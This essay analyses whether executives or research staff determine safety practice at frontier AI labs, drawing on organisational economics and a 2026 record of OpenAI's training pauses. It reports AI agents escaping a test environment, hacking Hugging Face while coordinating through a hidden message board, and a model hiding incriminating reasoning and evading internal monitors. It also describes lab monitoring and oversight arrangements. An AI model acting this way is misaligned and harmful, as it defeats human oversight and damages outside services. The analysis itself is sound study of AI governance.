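# Do leaders or research staff set safety practice at frontier AI labs?

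## What exactly is being claimed, and what would test it?

A frontier lab is a company that trains some of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. How carefully they work matters to people outside them. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (models that act on computers by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thought Anthropic had avoided an equally severe incident partly through luck.

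People who follow the labs tend to think that some are more careful than others, but they disagree about whether executives or the scientists and engineers deserve the credit or blame. Evidence comes from research on chief executives, studies of safety in dangerous industries, and the labs' public record.

Outsiders mostly know the labs by their leaders. Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded after arguing that Altman was commercialising AI too fast, as Ough recounts in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (2026). Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and is now a bitter critic of Altman, controls xAI, which has merged with his rocket company SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta. Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day management of Google DeepMind in 2026 to become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to The Week's *Google*.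 Koray Kavukcuoglu took over operations and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The State of AI's *Industry & Platforms*.

The labs' leaders are these people, other founders, and the few executives who control budgets, launches and senior appointments. Research staff are the scientists and engineers who build, test and monitor the models but have no authority over the company as a whole. Team leads are the managers between these two groups who turn company policy into a team's daily work. They decide, for example, whether to report a worrying test result to their superiors today or wait until after the launch.

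### Four layers of safety practice

Safety practice is what a lab does to prevent harm from its models, rather than what its documents promise. It has at least four layers, and the people who control one may have little say over another.

Written policy is the most visible layer. Its main document is the safety framework, a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for, what safeguards follow and who decides. Writing a framework counts as safety practice only to the extent that it changes what people do afterwards, so a lab where everyone ignores a well-written framework has bad safety practice.

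Safety practice also depends on money and computing power. A safety team needs machine time to run experiments, and it competes for that time with the team building the next model. OpenAI once promised about 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI much smarter than people. Nathan Lambert, who has trained models at the Allen Institute (ChinaTalk, *The AI Attention War*), judged in his newsletter Interconnects that OpenAI could no longer keep that promise as investment grew and competitors multiplied (*AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*). In effect, the people who made the promise were setting a different policy from the people who allocated the computing power.

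Another layer consists of decisions about whether to start a large training run, let staff use a new model inside the company, or sell it. In November 2026 staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely, and accused management of putting the race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, which retells a report by the news site Axios. Staff can object loudly to such decisions without having any power to make them.

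The last layer is everyday testing and monitoring, which involves many small choices, such as how hard to try to make a model misbehave before recording that it didn't, or how suspicious a log entry must look before a human reads it. A chief executive will never hear of most of these choices. Two teams with the same framework and budget could do this work very differently.

Much of the argument about who "really" runs the labs comes from people looking at different levels of decision-making. One person can point to the executive who controls the budget, another to the engineer who runs the tests, and both can be right.

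### The popular view

A common position is that any differences in how safely the labs operate must come from the people who run them. The argument is roughly that AI researchers have much the same training and habits of mind wherever they work, and they change employers often, so the labs' staff are much alike.

The part about staff is appealing because the same people keep turning up at different labs, which can make their employer seem unimportant. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes movement between labs as constant. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) covered the departures of senior researchers from Google DeepMind, including Noam Shazeer and John Jumper. The State of AI records that Jeff Dean also left Google in 2026, after 27 years, and took three well-known colleagues with him to found a company. Anthropic was founded by a group of people who had left OpenAI.

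In autumn 2024, Lambert came close to claiming that leaders set safety practice. "A company's employees mirror their leadership," he wrote in Interconnects, even if they do not realise it. He added that AI products in turn mirror the culture of the employees who build them, and that users can easily feel the difference between a model from Meta and one from Anthropic.

But this differs slightly from the popular view, because if staff take after their leaders, staff under different leaders will come to differ from one another, at least while they stay. Lambert also thought the cost of training new models was pushing safety testing at the top labs, whatever their cultures, towards the habits of ordinary big technology companies.

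Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, also doesn't fit neatly on either side. In his letter, *Bengio* (2026), he faulted Altman, Amodei and Hassabis by first name for speaking often about the dangers and doing too little about them, but he granted that chief executives face real constraints from shareholders, profit and rivalry. He addressed the letter to researchers and asked them to leave, which suggests he thought their choices could make a difference.

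### Two claims and two swaps

The popular view contains two claims, and they need separate tests.

The interchangeability claim is that swapping research staff between labs would leave each lab's safety practice about the same. The top-down claim is that differences between labs' leaders cause the differences in their safety practice. People often infer the top-down claim from the interchangeability claim, but this wrongly assumes that staff and leaders are the only possible sources of difference. Labs also differ in who owns them, how much cash they have, what they sell, and what procedures they inherited from people who left years ago.

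A thought experiment about two invented labs, Alder and Birch, makes the two claims precise. Alder finishes its full set of safety tests before nine in ten releases, and Birch before only five in ten.

Suppose the two labs swapped their research staff overnight but kept their leaders, team leads, budgets and written rules. If the interchangeability claim is correct, then once everyone had settled in, Alder would still finish its tests nine times in ten and Birch five times in ten. If the staff account for the whole difference, those figures would be reversed.

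If everyone then returns to their original lab and the labs exchange leaders instead, the top-down claim predicts that this time the figures will switch. Birch, under Alder's old leaders, will rise to nine, and Alder will fall to five. If leaders account for only half of the gap, both labs will end up at about seven.

Research programmes depend on trust and on knowledge that teams build by working together, as Axios notes in listing the costs of constant staff movement. A mass exchange of staff would therefore make testing worse for a while at both labs, even if the two groups of researchers were equally skilled and conscientious. A dip in testing quality in the first months would be evidence of disruption, not evidence that one lab's staff care more than the other's.

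Team leads need to be exchanged separately from the research staff. If both groups moved together and safety practice moved with them, nobody could tell which group was responsible.

Either claim can be true without the other, which gives four possible worlds:

| | Top-down claim true | Top-down claim false |
|---|---|---|
| **Interchangeability claim true** | The popular view. Exchange the staff and little changes; exchange the leaders and the labs trade places. | Differences come from something else, such as ownership, money or inherited procedures. Neither exchange changes much. |
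| **Interchangeability claim false** | Leaders make the difference through the people they choose. Exchange the staff and safety practice moves with them; exchange the leaders and it follows slowly, as they hire. | Staff make the difference and leaders go along with it. Exchange the staff and the labs trade places; exchange the leaders and little changes. |

The bottom-left world, where the top-down claim is true and the interchangeability claim is false, is possible. Suppose a cautious founder spends ten years hiring cautious people. If those people move to a rival, the caution leaves with them, so the interchangeability claim is false. But the lab had cautious people to lose because the founder hired them, so the top-down claim is true. Over a single year, staff may appear to set safety practice even though a leader shaped it through a decade of hiring. Any test of either claim therefore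 has to specify the period over which it measures influence.

A test of the claim also has to specify which layer of safety practice it measures. Alder and Birch differ in how often they finish their tests, which is everyday work. The same two exchanges might give the opposite result for budgets or release decisions, and then the question of whether leaders or staff set safety practice would have no single answer.

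### The case for watching the staff

Brookings' *Researchers United?* states the opposing view most directly. Its subtitle says that people who care about the future of AI should focus more on those who build it and less on their chief executives. The essay dates from about late January 2025, since it mentions the first week of the new Trump administration. Its author is a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for more than a decade. He appears to be Roy Bahat, because the acknowledgements thank the team at Bloomberg Beta, the venture capital firm Bahat heads. He also chairs a business roundtable on organised labour, according to the Aspen Institute's *Roy Bahat*. Both roles are relevant because venture capitalists make their living by backing talented people who leave large companies, which encourages a high opinion of technical talent, and because his interest in worker power predates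 the fame of AI labs.

His main argument is about supply and demand. Thousands of people could fill most roles at an ordinary technology company, but far fewer could do so at an AI lab, because the work often requires doctoral-level knowledge that takes years to acquire, plus experience with enormous clusters of chips that hardly anyone has run before. One accomplished technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. He accepts that the number has grown, but holds that very few people can extend what models can do, and that losing them could be fatal to a lab. Standout researchers were then earning $5 million a year or more, but Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that bidding in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most elite into the hundreds of millions.

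The other half of the case is that people who work on a model every day know which fixes might help and which will backfire, and they can act much faster than a government can pass a law. The essay's author thinks even fairly new hires can affect how a lab tests a new model. He also thinks staff are likelier than leaders to use their position well, because they hear more criticism, have less ego at stake in changing their minds and have less reason to maximise the share price at all costs. This part rests on his own observation and conversations with staff at several labs, who might be expected to agree.

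He concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a model's release, and that leaders control the money for training, which can cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. He acknowledges that some people have resigned after finding they could not change their company's direction, and that others will take their place, "often with similar ideas." He also admits that there is no sharp line between workers and bosses in these companies. To use their power, he says, staff would have to organise, for example by electing a representative to the board, and they had barely begun. So the essay is mainly about power that staff could have if they acted together.

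By October 2026 some of them were trying. Curi describes a small group of elite researchers challenging executives at OpenAI and other labs, and calls it an open question whether researchers or executives are doing more to shape the national debate about AI. An OpenAI investor made the scarcity argument from the employers' side, telling her that chief executives must take safety seriously and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. There were limits here too, as OpenAI had just fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. And influence over the national debate, or over which bills a company supports, isn't part of any of the four layers of safety practice, since a lab could change its lobbying completely and still test its models exactly as before.

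The staff-power view also conflicts with the popular view less than it seems to. Scarcity gives researchers bargaining power, but it does not make them different from one another, and the remark about replacements with similar ideas even hints that they are interchangeable. If researchers everywhere were powerful and much alike, they would push every lab in the same direction and raise the general level of care, while any remaining differences between labs could still come from the leaders. To contradict the top-down claim, staff would have to be powerful and also differ from lab to lab in ways that show up in safety practice.

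### What could fool the test

No one will swap the staff of two frontier labs to test the claim, so the evidence has to come from events that resemble a swap, and these are hard to interpret. For example, Google DeepMind changed its day-to-day leader in 2026, but Dean and his colleagues left in the same upheaval. If the lab's safety practice changes over the next year, either the change of leader or the departures could be the cause.

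Sorting and shared outside pressure can also produce the same patterns. Sorting means that people tend to join, be hired by and stay at organisations that suit their values, which can make a leader look influential when like-minded people have gathered in one place. Benton described a shared outside pressure after leaving Anthropic, saying "Competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety."

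## Who has the right to decide on safety in a lab, and who has the knowledge?

The people who can stop a dangerous project at a frontier lab are rarely the first to learn that it is dangerous. An engineer who gets a bad test result can't call off the launch, and the chief executive, who can, usually hears about the result only if somebody passes it up.

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole built a simple model of this situation that applies to any organisation with bosses and subordinates. They separated two kinds of power that people usually lump together. Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it often goes to whoever has the information.

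### How the model works

A lab's leader and the research staff who report to the leader have to choose among several options, such as releasing a model today, releasing it with an extra safeguard, or holding it back for more tests. At first, neither side knows which option is best. Some options are so harmful that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing, so somebody has to investigate.

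The leader investigates and learns the answer with probability E. The staff investigate separately and learn it with probability e. Either side can raise its chances by working harder, but the work is costly. Then one of three things happens:

1. If the leader has learned the answer, the leader picks the option he or she likes best.
2. If only the staff have learned the answer, they propose the option they like best, and the leader accepts it if their interests are close enough that it should beat doing nothing.
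3. If nobody has learned the answer, nobody acts.

The leader has formal authority in all three cases. The staff make the choice in practice only when they are informed and the leader is not. Their real authority is the probability of this, (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the leader is informed and e is the probability that the staff are.

How hard each side works depends on what it stands to gain. The leader's favourite option is worth B to the leader, and the staff's favourite option is worth b to the staff. They don't want quite the same things, so each side expects only a fraction of that value when the other side chooses. The leader gets αB from the staff's favourite, and the staff get βb from the leader's. A value of 1 for α or β would mean perfect agreement. If G(E) and g(e) are the costs of investigating, the payoffs are:

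Leader: EB + (1 − E)eαB − G(E)

Staff: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

Each side keeps investigating until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. Differentiating the leader's payoff with respect to E and the staff's with respect to e gives the first-order conditions, where G′ and g′ are the costs of a little extra effort:

Leader: (1 − αe)B = G′(E)

Staff: (1 − E)b = g′(e)

The leader's condition means that a leader with capable, like-minded staff has little reason to investigate, because the staff would probably have brought a good proposal anyway. The staff's condition means that their research is worthwhile only when the leader doesn't already know the answer, so they would have no reason to do any if the leader always knew.

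### A hundred decisions at Alder

Suppose that Alder, one of the two invented labs used earlier, faces 100 safety decisions in a year. Its chief executive is busy and learns the answer to one in five, so E = 0.2. Its staff are diligent and learn the answer to nine in ten, so e = 0.9. The chief executive settles 20 decisions. Of the other 80, the staff know the answer to 72, and their proposals go through. Nobody knows the answer to the last eight, so they lapse. The chief executive has formally made 92 decisions, although the staff determined 72 of them.

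Now suppose the chief executive makes more time for these decisions and learns the answer half the time. If the staff work as hard as before, the number of decisions they settle falls to 45 and only five lapse. But they probably won't work as hard, because the chief executive is now much more likely to overrule them. If the burden of each extra bit of effort grows in proportion to the effort they already make (g′ rises in proportion to e), their own chance of knowing drops from 0.9 to about 0.56. They then settle only 28 decisions and 22 lapse, so Alder has more unanswered safety questions than it had when the chief executive was less attentive.

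| | Leader knows (E) | Staff know (e) | Leader settles | Staff settle | Nobody settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy leader | 0.2 | 0.9 | 20 | 72 | 8 |
| Attentive leader, staff work as hard | 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Attentive leader, staff ease off | 0.5 | 0.56 | 50 | 28 | 22 |
| Busy leader hires like-minded staff | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| Staff hold the formal right to decide | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2 | 90 | 8 |

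I would not read much into the exact figures, since they depend on made-up costs.

 Only the directions carry over to a real lab.

The like-minded case matters most for the top-down claim. Suppose α is the chance that the staff and the leader favour the same option. If Alder's original staff agree with the chief executive half the time, then 36 of the 72 decisions they settle differ from what the chief executive would have chosen. Now the chief executive replaces them with people who agree nine times in ten, and relaxes, so that E falls to 0.1. The new staff settle 81 decisions, but only about eight differ from the chief executive's choice. The chief executive has got more of what he or she wanted by hiring people who agree, even though a count of decisions would suggest that the staff had gained power.

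The bottom row of the table shows what happens if the leader gives the formal right away. The staff decide whenever they know the answer, even if the leader knows it too, and the leader decides only when the staff don't know. The staff also have more reason to investigate, since nobody can overrule them, but the leader loses control.

Aghion and Tirole also analyse how overload, urgency, reputation and having several superiors affect subordinates' real authority. Overload and urgency are common at a frontier lab, where a chief executive may be raising money, testifying to legislators and launching products in the same week.

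The model needs two adjustments to fit a lab. First, in the model, nothing happens when nobody knows the answer, and that is harmless. At a lab, a training run already under way continues until someone stops it, so failing to decide can mean carrying on. Second, staff can know a great deal and still have no real authority. If a chief executive believes that the safety team would recommend delay whatever the tests showed, its recommendation carries no information, and the chief executive may as well ignore it.

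### Decision rights in the safety frameworks

A lab's safety framework is the natural place to look for who has formal authority over a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which new abilities could cause severe harm, including biology and chemistry. Of its two danger levels, "High" requires adequate safeguards before a model is released, and "Critical" also requires them during development.

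OpenAI's decision process is fairly clear on paper. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff from different parts of the company, reviews whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. What OpenAI calls "OpenAI Leadership" then receives this advice and makes the final decision. In May 2026, OpenAI added a separate document to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union, but kept the older framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

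So the advisers have the knowledge and the leaders have the right to decide, much as in the model. The group's report will inform the leaders, but only at second hand. If the leaders can't judge the tests themselves and nearly always accept the recommendation, real authority lies with the group, or with whoever wrote the results it read. To find out, an outsider would need to know how often the leaders have rejected the group's advice.

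Other labs' arrangements were harder to make out, at least in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found that most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" about big steps such as pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like a dedicated executive risk officer. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mentioned a related role without describing it, and the other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, got no credit on this point. Seven of the twelve got no credit for involving internal auditors.

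These findings are about documents, and Anthropic has since revised its policy. A company might have a clear chain of command that it hasn't published. But vague wording does matter in the model of authority. If the framework doesn't oblige anyone to act on a bad result, the staff who found it have to persuade a leader to act. If a result above a threshold automatically triggers a pause, the people who judge whether the AI model has crossed it have most of the real authority, even if a leader signs the order.

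Using public sources, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that humans still decide whether to go ahead with consequential steps. They list only senior decision-makers, not ordinary researchers: chief executives, chief scientists, safety and security committees, and "responsible scaling officers" (Anthropic's title for its risk officer).

### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

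Outsiders got a rare look at such a decision in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI stopped some of its own work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had never before paused AI development over safety.

OpenAI had two separate worries. In July, its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. Then a different model, later released as GPT-6 Astra, did so well on hacking tests that OpenAI thought it might be "Critical". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging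 Face attack.

OpenAI stopped several things at different times, which news reports often call "the pause". The fullest account is in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, completes it. Several entries concern reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

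| What OpenAI stopped | When | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face attack; restored case by case | The attack |
| Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release | Two weeks, after the attack | Time to secure research systems and extend monitoring |
| Work on Astra that fell short of stricter security rules | From 7 August; much of it still stopped on 18 August | Astra's possible "Critical" rating |
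| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August; restarted on 28 August | Need for safer systems and more evidence that the model would behave as intended |

Some other research and product work continued. After the two-week pause, OpenAI went on with smaller-scale training under stricter controls, but at the start of September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI confirmed the "Critical" rating on 1 September, four days after restarting the big run, and released Astra on 3 September.

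Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported on 30 July that Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in early August Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". He said this before OpenAI announced its finding about Astra on 7 August.

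#### Who raised the issue?

The Hugging Face attack and the Astra rating probably reached OpenAI's leaders in different ways. A chief executive doesn't need a specialist to explain that a break-in at another company is serious. Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The leaders knew there was a problem, whatever the staff proposed, so in the model's terms the attack raised E.

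Before the attack, though, nobody seems to have known enough. Forlini reported that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's employees didn't know about. OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which models used tools. This resembled one of Alder's lapsed decisions, except that the agents kept working while nobody made a decision.

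Astra's rating depended much more on specialists. OpenAI said that expert assessments and several days of internal tests had led it to conclude, the night before its 7 August announcement, that it could not rule out the "Critical" level. It didn't name the testers or the experts, but no chief executive could have reached that judgement without them, so the staff, perhaps with outside help, must have supplied the information.

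Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath that research observations showing "various degrees of misalignment" had caused the decision, according to Techmeme's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's decision to pace its AI development was caused*. Misalignment means a model acts against the goals its makers intended. This again points to researchers as the source, but Altman didn't identify the researchers or, in the published summary, the observations. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) took his public remarks as a sign that Astra itself was misaligned. OpenAI later called Astra its most aligned model to date, and Altman had been speaking of unreleased models in general, so the worry may have been about another model in development.

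Accounts also conflict on whether OpenAI kept its specialists in catastrophic risk together. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI said the team remained. Axios added that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had recently left. If the Financial Times was right, OpenAI broke up the team within weeks of having to decide whether a model had reached its highest danger level.

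#### Who decided?

Nobody has said who made the decision to pause. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout its three posts about the pauses, named no decision-maker and did not mention the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework, the final decision belonged to the leaders. Altman defended it in interviews, telling Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash* that safety mattered more than "any company's momentum". Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, briefed reporters. Both men answered for the decision, but that doesn't establish who made it.

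Pachocki also doesn't fit the division between leaders who decide and staff who know, because he is both a senior executive and a scientist who can read the test results himself. Putting someone like him near the top of a lab raises E without requiring the chief executive to learn about hacking.

The record fits at least two explanations. In the first, the testers had the real authority, because they reported that Astra might be "Critical", the framework then required stronger safeguards during development, and the leaders approved what followed more or less automatically. In the second, the attack had already convinced Altman to slow down, and Astra's results mainly affected how far and for how long. The early date of the training pause favours the second explanation for that decision. The first is more plausible for the pause in the Astra work, which came within a day of the finding and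 followed a rule that OpenAI had already written.

Even with the rule, someone had to decide which work met the new standard and when the big run could restart, and OpenAI hasn't said who made either decision. The leaders could also change the rule itself. On 18 August the company said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Leaders keep a good deal of control if they can change a threshold after staff have found that a model may have crossed it, even if, as here, the company says it wants the new version to be stricter.

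Decisions about money and people are easier to attribute. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing its own systems. Staff can ask for a change that large, but only leaders can order it. The new monitoring also takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. Brockman said that early in 2026 some of OpenAI's best engineers had built a highly secure test environment from scratch because they could see that models with strong hacking skills were coming. His interviewer asked why the company hadn't checked the test environment that the agents escaped from. Brockman replied that it too had been a real sandbox (an isolated environment for running risky software), but conceded that an effort like the current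 one might have been possible a couple of months earlier. OpenAI evidently had people who understood the danger, but it had not yet given them its full support.

Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a petition asking the US government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary, and that some in the industry saw the labs' pauses as a direct result. But Pachocki and Amodei also signed it, and both their companies endorsed it within hours, so we can't tell from the petition whether staff influenced their leaders.

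#### A new right for staff

One change that came out of the episode does transfer formal authority. OpenAI now automatically monitors its models during training and testing, and aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

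This resembles the bottom row of the Alder table, where the staff decide without asking. Under the new arrangement an unexplained event should also stop, whereas before it would probably have gone on until somebody understood it. A tired engineer at three in the morning can follow that rule much more easily than one that requires proof of danger before waking an executive.

How much authority the teams have gained will depend on details that OpenAI hasn't published, such as who can restart the work and what happens to an engineer whose false alarm delays training by a day. "Expected to pause" is weaker than "may pause without permission and without penalty". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's technical report on the model, says the people paged by the system can stop work "as appropriate", which again leaves room for judgement. OpenAI also introduced alignment tests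 that can block a new model from internal use, but the card doesn't specify who can waive a failed test.

### When AI agents do the research

AI agents now do much of the work at frontier labs, which challenges the assumption so far that staff know what is going on because they do the work. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, collected the companies' own figures. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic estimates that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents did 5.7 days of work for every day of human work.

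People can't read all of the agents' work. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read at most about one in a million overall. The companies chose what to disclose and how to measure it, so the figures don't allow a fair comparison between labs. Apollo uses the figures to argue for compulsory reporting. But even if people read a hundred times as large a share, staff would still learn about almost all of the work from other AI systems.

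That can weaken the staff's position without giving anything to the leaders. The Alder example shows how if we add agents to the model, which Aghion and Tirole did not do. The chief executive still knows the answer to 20 questions in 100. The staff have stopped running most tests themselves and can work out the answer independently only 30% of the time, while the agents find an answer 90% of the time. The staff then settle 24 decisions from their own knowledge. In another 50, the humans approve whatever the agents recommend, and about six lapse. The staff might still present all 74 proposals to the chief executive, to whom nothing would seem to have changed.

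An agent with no ambitions of its own could still mislead everyone above it by leaving an odd result out of a summary, just as a careless team lead could. It matters whether the agents' recommendations serve the lab's interests, the same condition that α expresses for human staff. A leader can judge α for people from years of working with them, but for a new model has to rely on tests that other models may have helped to run.

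Brockman described a mild case of this at OpenAI. About a month before a deadline, one of its models had improved the design of the company's new chip. The engineers chose to use the remaining time to get more improvements from the model instead of working out what it had done. When they read the changes later, they found that many were ideas already on their own list. Brockman said people should understand the systems they create and feel accountable for them, but he thought this choice was sound because the engineers could verify that the design was correct without understanding every change. Safety research often lacks such a check. Researchers don't yet have an equivalent way to verify that a model will behave well when it thinks nobody is testing it.

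Staff may also be losing one of their best ways to monitor the models. Developers can read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and look for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks. In most of these tests, people had asked the model to hide, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. Even so, Pachocki wrote in September that one of the main tools for checking whether models follow instructions was becoming less effective (Fortune, 2026).

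None of this has yet changed who has the formal right to decide. Pistillo and colleagues found that companies had handed over less to AI in decision-making than in any other area, and that people still set the broad direction and make the consequential decisions. They expect that to change, because human approval slows down an otherwise automated process. In one Anthropic project, AI agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction.

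AI could instead strengthen the leaders. A chief executive who once depended on the safety team to explain a test could ask an agent to read all the logs and answer questions directly. That would raise E and, by the staff's first-order condition, give researchers less reason to investigate. If they stopped, the chief executive would have no independent way to find out if the agent was wrong.

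## How much do chief executives change what companies do?

A lab's leaders can have the final say on every big decision and still make little difference to what the lab does. If any plausible chief executive would decide the same way, swapping Alder's leaders for Birch's would change nothing, and the top-down claim would be false. Frontier labs are too few and too young to study this statistically, but economists and management scholars have been trying to measure chief executives' influence on ordinary companies since 1972.

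Researchers have started from opposite assumptions about how much chief executives matter. In 1984, Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason set out upper echelons theory, which holds that organisations come to reflect their top managers. According to the theory, as Dessein and Santos (2021) explain in *Managerial Style and Attention*, executives face far more information than they can take in, so their backgrounds and values influence what they notice and choose. Sociologists such as Michael Hannan and John Freeman had argued in the 1970s that inertia leaves top managers much less able to change their organisations than this theory suggests.

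### Following managers from firm to firm

A company that borrows heavily under one boss may do so no matter who runs it. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) used a mover study, which follows people from one company to another to separate the person's influence from the company's. If two companies both borrow more than usual while the same manager is there, the manager may be the reason. Economists can use the same method to study researchers who change labs.

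The study covered slightly over 500 executives who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American firms between 1969 and 1999, and it included every year of data for the roughly 600 firms involved. Only 117 of them had moved from one chief executive job to another. The rest included finance chiefs, chief operating officers and heads of divisions.

For each company policy they estimated this equation:

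y = α + γ + βX + λ(CEO) + λ(CFO) + λ(others) + ε

Here y is the policy at one firm in one year, such as the number of companies it bought. The year effect, α, captures whatever affected all firms that year, and the firm effect, γ, captures lasting differences between firms. X contains things that change over time, such as the firm's size and profits. The λ terms are the manager effects, one for each executive who moved, grouped into chief executives, chief financial officers and others. Each is roughly the average difference between a firm's policy during that manager's time there and what the rest of the equation predicts, taken across the manager's firms. The error term, ε, is whatever remains.

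Bertrand and Schoar ran the equation without the manager effects, then added them and measured the change in adjusted R-squared. This is the share of variation that the equation accounts for, with a deduction for the number of terms it uses. It rose by just over four percentage points on average, but by much more for some policies. The last column of the table below comes from a separate check, described after the table.

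| Policy | No manager effects | Chief executives added | All executives added | Carry-over to next firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisitions per year | 25% | 28% | 36% | 0.49 |
| Overheads as a share of sales | 46% | 83% | 83% | 0.14 |
| Research and development spending | 78% | 79% | 83% | 0.65 |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 71% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Debt as a share of capital | 39% | 39% | 41% | 0.40 |
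| Return on assets | 72% | 74% | 77% | 0.31 |

Chief executives account for the whole increase in explained variation in overheads, a measure Bertrand and Schoar used as a sign of cost-cutting. For acquisitions, most of the increase came from other executives, mainly heads of divisions and chief operating officers. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, so whoever runs it would count in this study as the head of a division. A study of only the chief executives of whole companies would miss that person.

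A manager effect could reflect one eventful period at one firm, so Bertrand and Schoar tested how strongly a manager's deviation from the norm at one firm predicted the deviation at the next. For acquisitions the carry-over was 0.49, meaning that a manager whose first firm made one more acquisition a year than expected went on to a firm that made about half an acquisition more than expected. The researchers also repeated the test as if each manager had joined the second firm three years early. The carry-over almost vanished (for acquisitions it was −0.02), which suggests that the changes came after the manager arrived.

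Even so, they didn't claim to have measured cause and effect, since boards don't hire executives at random. The table's result for overheads also looks odd, because overheads show by far the biggest improvement in fit but one of the weakest carry-overs. If the manager effects were capturing personal style, a policy that depended so heavily on the chief executive should have followed that executive to the next job.

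### Random managers do just as well

Twenty years later, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, tried to repeat the study and mostly got weaker results. They then ran a placebo test, assigning managers at random to firms where they had never worked. These made-up careers generally produced results as strong as the real ones.

Suppose a firm makes two more acquisitions a year than usual for five years. A researcher then assigns those years, and five ordinary years at another firm, to a manager who worked at neither. The average across the two firms is one extra acquisition a year, so the equation would show a manager effect of that size, even though acquisitions rose at only one firm. Unusual company policies tend to last several years, so if the researcher assigns hundreds of managers this way, many will be matched with an unusual period.

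The placebo test is so damaging because the random managers can't have had any influence. If the fit improves just as much with random managers as with real ones, the improvement is not evidence of managers' style.

That doesn't prove that managers have no influence. Jarosiewicz and Ross suggest that style may be too complex to show up in financial statements. Bertrand and Schoar's carry-over check is harder to explain away than the improvement in fit, because a manager has to show the same pattern at two companies. But in *Managers with and without Style*, Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) had already found evidence that managers don't carry their styles from one employer to another, and had called the standard statistical test unsuitable for detecting style. The mover study is still a clever design, but its best-known result now gives weak support to the top-down claim.

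### Profits and luck

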